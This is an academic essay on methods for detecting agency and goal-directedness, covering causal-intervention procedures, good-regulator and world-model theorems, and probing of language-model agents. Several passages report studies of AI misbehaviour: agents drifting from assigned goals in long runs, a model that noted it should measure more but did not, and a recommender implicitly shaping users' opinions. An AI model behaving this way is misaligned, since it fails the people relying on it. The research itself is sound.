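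To test for this, the experimenter uses a mechanism intervention, which changes how one variable depends on others and gives the system a chance to adapt. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways, by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left:

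P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30. Changing either probability can reverse the better choice:

| p (goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

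If the experimenter changes only q, to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese should switch to the left. If both probabilities change, it should keep going right. Changing both is a useful check because a mouse that switched sides whenever conditions changed would get it wrong. A small change may not test the mouse, because its best choice may stay the same. With p at 0.75 and q at 0.6, choosing right still gives a 0.55 chance of getting the cheese, so a mouse that keeps going right has not failed.

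For a mechanism intervention, the experimenter has to keep the new probabilities in place over many trials and see where the mouse's behaviour settles. Secretly moving the cheese on a single trial would not qualify, because even a very hungry mouse would go to the wrong side.

### From experiments to a graph

An observer of an unfamiliar system may not know which of its variables are choices and which are goals. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding out:

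1. List the variables, and find a way to measure and change each one and its mechanism. For the mouse, the variables are the direction it chooses, the position it reaches and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Hold everything else fixed, change one variable or mechanism, and see whether another responds. If it does, draw an arrow between them. Repeat this for every pair.
3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, run two more tests. Cut the variable at the start of the arrow off from everything it affects, and check that the response continues. Then cut the responding variable off from everything it affects, and check that the response stops. If both are true, call the arrow "terminal".
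4. Mark a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads to its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leads from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the cheese's location. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter instead puts the mouse on a random square, whatever it tries to do, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location, which shows it had been choosing a direction for the sake of the result. The finished graph marks the direction as a decision, the cheese as a utility and the position as neither.

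The third step can sometimes separate goals that MEG can't, such as getting cheese and avoiding hunger, but only if the observer has thought of both. An experimenter could keep the mouse fed, so that cheese no longer affects its hunger, and then move the cheese. If the mouse still adapts, it wants cheese for some other reason. Manusky and colleagues did something similar when they let mice drink their fill before the test.

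Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions, some of them demanding. The system must always choose the best action, whatever the experimenter changes, and break ties the same way each time. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The number of checks also grows quickly as variables are added. The mouse example's three variables and three mechanisms make 30 ordered pairs, and the basic version of the procedure checks each pair under every setting of the other four. The paper works through its examples in theory and reports no experiments on real systems.

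The procedure can also miscount agents. If a person and a robot have the same utility, it treats them as one agent. It might therefore classify a honeybee colony as a single agent if all the workers' choices served one outcome, but it would also count separate animals as one agent if they happened to want the same thing. The procedure also misses an agent that can benefit from its choices only by changing how another agent decides to act.

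### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent under this definition, although it passes the feedback tests as long as its heater works normally. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. When the temperature falls below the set level, the thermostat switches the device on, the room gets colder, and the device stays on. The thermostat still responds to the temperature, but its rule for responding hasn't adapted to the new consequences.

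But if the designers had known that the device would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. So the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about policies that come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. The policy is fixed once training ends, so it generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. An experimenter can check this for a game-playing policy by retraining a copy under rules that turn a winning move into a losing one. *E. coli* may be similar. If swimming toward sugar started to kill the cells, a single bacterium would probably keep doing it, but natural selection might change the behaviour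 over many generations.

Overlooking how a system was created can lead to mistakes about what it is trying to influence. One proposal for a content recommender was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But designers usually build such a model from records of past users' behavior. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the records would be different, and so would the predictions and the policy trained on them. Kenton and colleagues argue that such a recommender can be seen as influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though a diagram of the finished system suggests otherwise.

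### An insight or a defect?

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This explains why a thermostat suits its job so well even though it can't find a better rule itself. Anyone predicting how the next version of a game-playing policy will respond to a change in the rules should therefore look at the training process, because the current policy may reveal little about that response.

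But including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. A chair would pass because its carpenter would have made it differently for a taller customer. The rock in the pipe would also pass if a plumber had chosen it for its size. In these cases the person does all the adapting, so we learn almost nothing about the object from the result.

It also makes the verdict depend on a system's history, as Millikan's account of function does. If a computer error happened to produce an exact copy of a trained policy, the two would make the same moves in every game, but only the original would have a creation process that adapts.

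Leaving out the creation process causes a different problem. A fixed chess policy can respond to threats and exploit mistakes, and an opponent who assumed it had no goal would predict its moves badly. But the policy fails the test because it would still play for checkmate if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game. This looks like a false negative, as does the self-maintenance tests' result for the torpedo. The result is more useful as a warning that the policy's pursuit of checkmate depends on the conditions in which it was trained.

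The long-trained rat is in a similar position when it works for pellets it no longer wants. Its past learning corresponds to the training process, and its habit corresponds to the fixed policy. Unlike the fixed policy, the rat can still learn, so it may eventually give up the habit.

### Fixed rules that adapt

A program can also adapt without any change to its code. Kenton and colleagues discuss bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. Their rules are fixed, but each choice depends on the results of earlier ones. If the rewards change, the program can switch to a better option, and the procedure correctly marks its choice as a decision and the reward as a utility.

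A trained policy with a memory could pass in the same way. Its weights, the numbers set by training, would stay fixed, but if a move that used to win now lost, the policy could store the loss in memory and switch to another move later in the same episode. The verdict on trained policies therefore applies only to those that don't adapt in this way.

Language-model agents are a good test case because they can read about a change or see the results of their earlier actions. The evidence so far is mixed. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) studies a trained agent moved to a new harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic that connect a model to its task. The new harness offered extra actions that made better results possible, but the model succeeded less often with the same weights. The paper attributes this to training, which leaves a model with relative scores for different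 actions. The same weights can produce different scores through another interface.

This resembles a habit, but it doesn't prove that the model had no goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect limited ability. The model may have been pursuing the right result but used the new actions poorly.

*Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, switched the agents' goal partway through a run. The longer the earlier phase had lasted, the more the agents departed from their assigned goal, in both their actions and their stated goals. When the switch was the only pressure on them, any different goal they stated was nearly always a mixture of the assigned goal and the competing one. This resembles the effect of long training on rats, although it happened within a single run and may have a different cause. The experiment also changed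 the agents' instructions rather than the consequences of their actions, so it doesn't directly test Kenton and colleagues' definition.

### Making sure the system knows

A system that doesn't adapt may have no goal, or it may not know that anything has changed. Experimenters can explain a change to a person, but a rat has to experience it, and the experience may need to be specific. In several experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, a single pairing of sugar with illness reduced lever pressing only if the rats tasted the sugar again before the test. But the psychologist Robert Rescorla found a reduction without this second taste.

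Balleine and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar, and then made them ill. The rats immediately did less of the second action, which came just before the sugar, but reduced the first only after tasting the sugar again. An observer who tested only the first action before that tasting might have mistaken it for a habit.

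Even explicit instructions can be misunderstood. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) studied 107 people who had trained for one or three days to press keys for money, then changed one of the rewards so that it cost them money. Most people adapted, and the length of training made no difference. Those who seemed to act out of habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The team also reanalysed two earlier studies that had used food, and found that apparent habits depended on how well the procedure had put people off the food.

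With an unfamiliar system, an experimenter needs separate evidence that the system has registered the change. Adams had this evidence because the long-trained rats pressed the lever less once the unpleasant pellets returned. An unknown organism might provide it by starting to reject a substance it used to absorb. Some systems may have no way to register the change. For example, a Lenia pattern that returns to its usual shape after each disturbance seems to keep no record of where its earlier turns led.

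The most general way to teach a system the new consequences of its actions is to let it experience them many times, as Kenton and colleagues do with the mouse. The experimenter must then decide how long to wait, since a bandit algorithm might adapt within a few dozen trials while a population of bacteria might take many generations.

Repeated experience also makes the test easier to pass. A rat with a firm habit will press less if each press keeps producing unpleasant pellets, because the taste punishes the movement. The rat has then adapted to the consequences, as Kenton and colleagues require, but it may not have expected them. Adams and Dickinson ruled out this kind of learning by leaving pellets out of the final test. To find out whether an unfamiliar system anticipates results, an experimenter could change the value of a result outside the usual task, then watch what the system does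 before its actions produce that result again.

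## Evidence from inside the system: internal models and decoded goals

A rat that stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants seems to know what pressing leads to. If every goal-directed system needed such knowledge, an observer could look for it inside an unfamiliar one. Internal evidence might also settle questions that behavioural evidence does not, such as whether a medical AI chose an odd treatment because of its goal or because of a false belief about a drug. Several theorems connect success at a task with an internal model of the surroundings, but their assumptions and definitions of a model differ.

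### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator responds to events in some other system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call the regulator optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H(Z) = −sum over all outcomes z of p(z) log p(z)

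They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so there is a function h for which:

response = h(event)

All the responses an optimal regulator uses for a given event must have the same outcome. If two of them had different outcomes, the regulator could make outcomes less varied by favouring the response that leads to the more common one, so it wouldn't be optimal. A simpler regulator would always use just one of these responses.

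A heating system might keep a room at 20°C by running on high on cold days, low on mild days and not at all on warm days. Conant and Ashby would call this system a model of the weather because its settings correspond to the weather. They concluded that the brain, as far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

But a model in this sense can be trivial. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a regulator that just copied the state of a complicated system would count as a model of it. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system, so it never has to infer anything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that h could be constant, with the same response to every event. The definition of success also doesn't require the regulator to achieve any particular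 goal. A heating system that kept the room at exactly 40°C would have an entropy of zero, whatever temperature the people in the room wanted.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* proves a stronger result under four conditions. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive some information early and the rest later, and store as little as it can in between. The later information must also be able to change the task in enough ways that any difference in what the early information implies about the system could change which decision is best. Such a regulator must store exactly what the early information implies about the probable state of the system. A driver who studies a map before learning the destination has to remember the streets, while one who only drives to the airport needs only a list of turns.

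### What adaptable agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, start from the idea behind *Discovering Agents*, that an agent would change its behaviour if it knew its actions had different consequences. They ask what an agent must know to make good decisions when it has been told about a change but has had no chance to practise, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that can make good decisions without practice, across a wide enough range of changes, must have learned a causal model, which specifies what affects what and with what probabilities.

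The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. An experimenter announces that a machine will make it rain on a randomly chosen share p of days and leave the weather alone on the others. If the natural chance of rain is q, the new chance is:

p + (1 − p)q

If the person starts taking the umbrella when p reaches 37.5%, q must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The experimenter has learned how often it normally rains by watching when the person takes the umbrella. By changing other variables in the same way, the experimenter can recover the probabilities and causal links among everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate.

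The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in its environment, including random mixtures of changes. The best decision must depend on what the environment is like, and the agent's choice must not alter the parts of the environment that affect its utility. Taking an umbrella meets this last condition because it doesn't change the weather. The theorem doesn't cover the mouse on the ice, because the mouse's movement changes its position. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this last restriction.

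Richens and colleagues study new goals instead of new environments. Their agent is given goals of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and the probabilities of moving between them must stay the same over time.

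An observer can then extract a model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The observer asks the agent to commit to one of two outcomes over the next 100 presses, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A capable agent should choose "more" if k is 10 and "at most" if k is 50. The observer can infer the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches, which is near 30.

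If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the theorem limits the error in the observer's estimate to:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate can be wrong by at most about 7 percentage points. With goals of up to 1,001 steps, the limit is about 2 points. An agent that can pursue long enough goals can therefore fail fairly often and still reveal an accurate model.

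Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The average error still fell at roughly the rate the theorem would suggest as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to environments the agent can't fully observe and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a model.

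### A model is not a goal

These theorems imply that a competent system has a model, but a system can have a model without pursuing goals. A weather simulation contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but isn't trying to bring about rain or sunshine. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to build AI systems that only make predictions, to avoid the risks of agents. An unfamiliar system that contains an accurate model might be only a predictor of this kind.

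The lack of a model also doesn't rule out agency. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can behave perfectly without revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. Their main theorem also doesn't apply to systems that can't take on new goals. Nobody can instruct *E. coli* to swim to a chosen spot, and a game-playing policy may only ever play to win. Of the seven systems, a language-model agent is the best candidate for applying the theorem because it accepts new goals.

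Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that someone could work out a model from the system's choices. Richens and colleagues make clear that it doesn't show the system uses the model to plan. The theorem is also nearly circular as a test of agency, because the observer must first establish that the system achieves a wide range of goals almost as well as possible, which is already better evidence of goal-directedness than the model would be.

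### Reading internal states as beliefs

Another approach is to check whether an observer can consistently treat the system's internal states as beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can do this for every successful regulator.

A thermostat shows how an observer can interpret a system's internal states as beliefs. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Once the room is in this range, the temperature is 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After a minute of heating, an agent with that belief would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor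 reads 21, the heater turns off, and the new belief, "20 or 21", is correct. If it reads 20, the heater stays on, and "19 or 20" is still correct. These beliefs are less precise than the sensor readings, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to discard information it doesn't need.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers even a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. A detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously, but they have not yet worked out how to measure triviality. Without such a measure, the theorem can't separate agents from other regulators.

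Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a stricter definition of agency. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker has to infer hidden facts from clues. The observer assigns a set of probabilities about the hidden facts to each of the system's internal states, and chooses a reward that represents the goal. Biehl and Virgo call the system together with this interpretation an agent if it meets two conditions. Whenever the system receives an input, its new state must correspond to the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, and its output must always be the best choice given those probabilities and the reward.

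Suppose a device has to point to the side where some cheese is hidden, and receives clues that are right 80% of the time. It adds one to a counter for each clue that favours the right and subtracts one for each that favours the left. The observer can interpret a count of k as this belief:

P(cheese on the right) = 4^k / (4^k + 1)

A count of 0 means a 50% chance that the cheese is on the right, 1 means 80%, and 2 means about 94%. Each additional clue favouring the right multiplies the odds by four, as Bayes' rule requires. If the device points right when the count is positive and left when it is negative, it always makes the best choice for finding the cheese.

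The same device also fits the opposite goal. The observer could interpret a positive count as the belief that the cheese is on the left, and the device would then be pointing away from the cheese as well as it could. Both interpretations are consistent because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to agree with one another and with the actions, but not with the world. This realistically allows an agent to be mistaken about its surroundings, but it means that even complete knowledge of the device's workings doesn't reveal its goal. Evidence about what the clues normally indicate would make one interpretation more natural.

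The conditions also seem to allow an empty problem in which every action earns the same reward, which even a rock could solve. In other ways they are too strict. If the counter couldn't go above 3, another clue favouring the right would leave the count unchanged when the belief should have become stronger, so the interpretation would fail. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that the conditions exclude approximate reasoning, which probably rules out most natural interpretations of living things. They also assume that the observer already knows exactly how the system's internal states change. The test therefore can't be used where tracing the mechanism is hopeless, which is where Dennett recommended the intentional stance.

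### Can't do it, or doesn't try?

Researchers can give language models tasks, record their internal activity and change it, so these models are unusually convenient to study. But a model that fails at a task may lack the ability, may not be using the ability it has, or may have misunderstood the situation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates ability from its use by testing the parts of a task first. Its score is:

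GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate how tall a tower it could build if it measured as carefully in the full task. Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. If a model could build towers averaging 17 centimetres but builds towers averaging 16, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

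In spring 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task, and the longer conversation didn't explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

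The score also differed from task success. When models had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them despite random errors and distractions, none did so perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the limit of their abilities. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

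A model with a low score may still have goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to give short answers or finish quickly, and it might be pursuing those aims instead of building a precise tower. Interpreting the score also requires assuming that the model understands how the parts fit together, which the team checked by reading the transcripts. Researchers couldn't ask an unfamiliar organism to do one part of a task at a time.

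### Looking inside a language-model agent

An early attempt to find goal-directedness in a network's internal activity appears in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. It compares two ways of producing a policy, such as choosing one at random and choosing one that does well on a random reward function. A policy's score is how much more likely it is to come from the more goal-directed method:

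G(policy) = P(policy | more goal-directed method) / P(policy | less goal-directed method)

The researchers trained classifiers to estimate this ratio in 10,000 small simulated environments. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place, which policies that pursued rewards did less often. They then trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every word or word fragment, and others on only one, which was meant to resemble a reward that comes only at the end of a long task. A classifier could use the copies' internal activity to distinguish the two groups, even when the researchers retrained the copies on a different set of problems. The classifier detected how the models had been trained, so an observer would need further evidence to conclude that one group had more of a goal than the other.

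Arghal and colleagues looked inside the GPT-OSS-20B agent, the one drawn to useless keys, to find out whether its wrong moves made sense given how it represented the maze. The mazes came in five sizes and six wall densities. In the smallest mazes (7 by 7 squares), 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in the largest. Every move was optimal in mazes without obstacles, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes.

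The agent's behaviour gave some reason to think it was pursuing the goal square. It did equally well in reflected and rotated mazes, and when it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The team used probes, small models trained to extract a chosen piece of information from a network's internal activity. One probe was trained to identify what was on a square, given this activity and the square's coordinates. Others were trained to predict the agent's next moves or its distance from the goal. The team compared activity just before the model began its written reasoning with activity just after.

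| What the probe had to identify | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |

The model's activity therefore contained a rough map of the maze, which became harder to read as the next move became easier to predict. The probe usually identified the goal square but also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, and its top prediction was on average less than two squares from the correct one. It was much worse at finding walls. Another probe, applied to the model's activity before reasoning, predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing, so the activity also contained some information about a longer plan.

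Some of this accuracy may come from the probe rather than the model. A simple linear probe, which can only add up weighted signals, identified 39.1% of squares correctly, while a small neural network identified about 70%. A more flexible probe may find information that the model stores in a complicated form, but it can also compute part of the answer itself. Arghal and colleagues checked for this in the predicted moves by trying probes of different sizes. If the probes were solving the mazes, we would expect the largest to be consistently the best, but it was not.

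### Did the agent act on the map?

Arghal and colleagues next treated the decoded maps as the agent's beliefs and calculated the best moves on them. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The team concluded that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

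This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The real maze predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did, averaging about 87% across the five sizes. Among moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 87% were right in the real maze at the smallest size and 61% at the largest. In those cases the agent apparently had better information than the probe recovered. Some moves that are wrong in the real maze would also look right on any inaccurate map by chance, so a comparison with randomly distorted maps would help. Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to forcing each blurred map to have a single goal square. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves, although this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

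A direct test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. The team took pairs of mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They then copied activity from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other, a method called activation patching. Copying activity at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying it at all layers together did change the move, but only when they copied it at the part of the prompt that described the maze or just before the model's answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is rather like showing it a different maze, so this doesn't reveal where the model stores its goal, if it stores it in any one place.

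The probes had therefore found information that was present in the model, but the team could not show that it was guiding the model's actions. The model may have been acting on another copy of the same information.

### Only what someone thought to label

The square-reading probe could label a square as agent, goal, wall, open floor, or padding outside the maze, but it had no label for a key. The decoded maps therefore could not show that keys attracted the agent. This became clear only from its behaviour in mazes that contained a key.

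The "goal" here was the square that the prompt marked as the goal. A probe that finds this square shows that the model has registered its position, but a model told to avoid the square might represent it just as clearly. To show that the model is trying to reach the square, an observer has to connect the representation to the model's choices.

Richens and colleagues raise the more general problem that a probe needs a list of possible states before it can start. They also note that it can be unclear whether a decoded model of the world belongs to the network, the probe or both. Their own method avoids these difficulties by working only from the agent's choices, but it needs a list of the environment's states and an agent that accepts instructions. Some researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, which find recurring patterns in a network's activity without labels, though someone still has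 to work out what each pattern stands for.

When a system is navigating a maze, researchers can check a probe's labels against the maze itself. If they were studying an organism from another planet, they might train a probe to detect nearby food from the organism's internal activity, get excellent results, and never learn that the organism was following a magnetic field that happened to be stronger near the food. Moving the food away from the field would expose the mistake, but only if someone had thought to measure magnetism.

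## What the observer must choose before any test can run

Before any test of agency, the observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables to record, which goals to consider and how long to watch. These choices make up the observer's frame. They limit what the test can find, as when an observer never thinks to measure magnetism. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no verdict about agency can be reached without a frame.

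The conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* can be divided into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. Arguably, an observer can judge each condition only relative to something the system itself doesn't determine.

There is a strong case that the observer must choose the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a program that learns with a neural network, the agent could be the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The best policy for the agent can depend on where the observer draws the boundary.

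The case that the source of an action depends on the observer's choices is weaker. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its own collapse. Under Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the answer does depend on which variables the observer puts in the causal model, as Abel and colleagues point out. But a model of the wall that left out the wrecking ball would be a bad one, because it would omit the cause of the collapse.

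Adaptivity is the least convincing of the four. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it responds differently to different inputs, but not in the sense of changing its response to the same input. Whether it adapts is a different question in each sense, and neither answer depends on the observer.

The argument also moves rather quickly from each condition separately to all four together. An agent has to meet all four in the same frame. A rock might meet each condition in some frame but never all four in the same one, and it would then not count as an agent in any frame.

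### A goal for any behaviour

The premise about goals is the strongest, because an observer can always write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. If a system turns left or right ten times, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences. Whichever one it produces, even by chance, such a function gives that sequence 1 and the other 1,023 sequences 0. Abel and colleagues mention an even emptier case, a reward of zero for every outcome, which makes all behaviour equally good. They also describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C. It could have the goal of doing so, just as a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

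These goals fit perfectly only because the observed turns could not have contradicted them. The zero reward doesn't predict any particular turn. The tailor-made function does, but the observer writes it after seeing the turns and would have had one chance in 1,024 of getting it right beforehand. So although the behaviour alone doesn't determine the goal, some goals are much better hypotheses than others.

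### Looking for the boundary in the data

Researchers have tried to find the boundary by calculation instead of choosing it. One approach uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that screen a system off from its surroundings. If z is the inside, b the blanket and s the surroundings, then:

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

An observer who already knows the state of a system's Markov blanket learns nothing more about the inside of the system by looking at its surroundings. For a thermostat's switch, the blanket might include the history of the sensor's readings and the heater's output. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea to simplify statistical calculations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others later made it part of the free energy principle, a mathematical framework for describing anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings.

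Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses a feature of the scientist's model with a boundary in the world. *The empire strikes back* (2021) defends the framework by arguing that Pearl and Friston use the same concept in different mathematical settings. But Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that even the definitions within the free energy literature are not all equivalent.

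Under Pearl's definition, a system's Markov blanket includes the other direct causes of whatever the system directly affects, so it need not resemble a surface. If the heater's output depends on both the thermostat's switch and the mains supply, the mains supply is part of the switch's blanket.

Blankets are also too common to identify agents. In a cellular automaton, a wide enough ring of cells screens off whatever is inside it, even if the inside is empty. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that such blankets come from how the cells are connected, regardless of what the cells do. In their view, a blanket shows only one of exponentially many possible ways to divide a system. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), another defence of the framework, argues that essentially all systems with enough variables have at least approximate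 blankets.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look instead for parts of the world that carry information from their past into their future. They use three scores:

organismal individuality: A* = I(S′; S)

colonial individuality: A = I(S′; S | E)

environmental determination: nC = I(S′; E | S)

S is the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the present state of its environment. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing contributes to predicting another, and the bar means "if the observer already knows". Suppose the system is a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and its environment is a second lamp that is on or off at random:

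| Rule for the lamp | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the second lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch if the second lamp is on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, neither lamp alone helps predict the next state, but the two together determine it. Krakauer and colleagues associate this kind of dependence with colonies and microbes, which persist through constant interaction with their surroundings.

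The scores measure individuality, not agency. A coin that lands at random and then lies untouched on a table has an A* of 1. A room that a heating system keeps at exactly 20°C has an A* of 0 if temperature is the only variable, because a constant temperature leaves nothing to predict. In this case, A* misses the perfect regulation that feedback tests are meant to detect.

To find a boundary, an observer would compare different ways of dividing the variables into system and environment. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives the number of possible divisions as 2^n − 2 for n variables, which is more than 10^30 even for a ten-by-ten grid of cells. Adding variables to the system never lowers A* or A, so the largest system always scores at least as high as any smaller one. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that a precise boundary would require a penalty for size, which someone has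 to choose.

### A pattern that keeps changing its cells

A Lenia pattern leaves its old cells behind as it glides across the grid, just as a flame leaves behind the fuse it has burned. A ring of cells fixed around the pattern's starting position remains a Markov blanket, but it eventually surrounds only empty grid.

The individuality scores have a similar problem. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) points out that they compare the same variables from one step to the next. If the system is a fixed block of cells, its future depends largely on whether a pattern is approaching from outside. The observer could instead use variables that travel with the pattern, such as its heading, but would first have to find and follow the pattern. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this the problem of identity over time. A measure may highlight interesting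 cells at two moments without showing which of them belong to the same object.

Beck and Ramstead wrote a program that lets the boundary move. At each moment, it labels every element as object, boundary or environment, favouring labels that give the simplest description of the whole. They trained it on 200 simulated flames. In its best solutions, the object was the flame, the boundary lay at the front and back of the burning zone, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Some lower-scoring solutions labelled the burned fuse as the object instead.

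The simplest description isn't always unique. The program analysed Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass a swing from one end to the other. In its most common solution, the moving balls were the object and the still ones the environment. In another, the still balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both match ways people see the toy. In Particle Lenia, a version made of moving particles, a cell-like cluster formed. The program divided the cluster's history into five objects, and gave its membrane a new label after the membrane grew rotating arms. An observer who wanted to test the whole cluster for agency would have to combine these objects into one.

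Doubrovinski uses both observation and experiment to identify individuals. A chain of regions counts as one continuing individual if each region's contents largely determine those of the next and changes to an earlier region carry through to later ones. A pattern could therefore replace all its cells and remain the same individual. Two identical patterns count as separate if changing one doesn't affect the other.

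Like LuValle and colleagues' coupling score, however, this method could miss patterns that correct disturbances, because a full repair erases what the experimenter changed.

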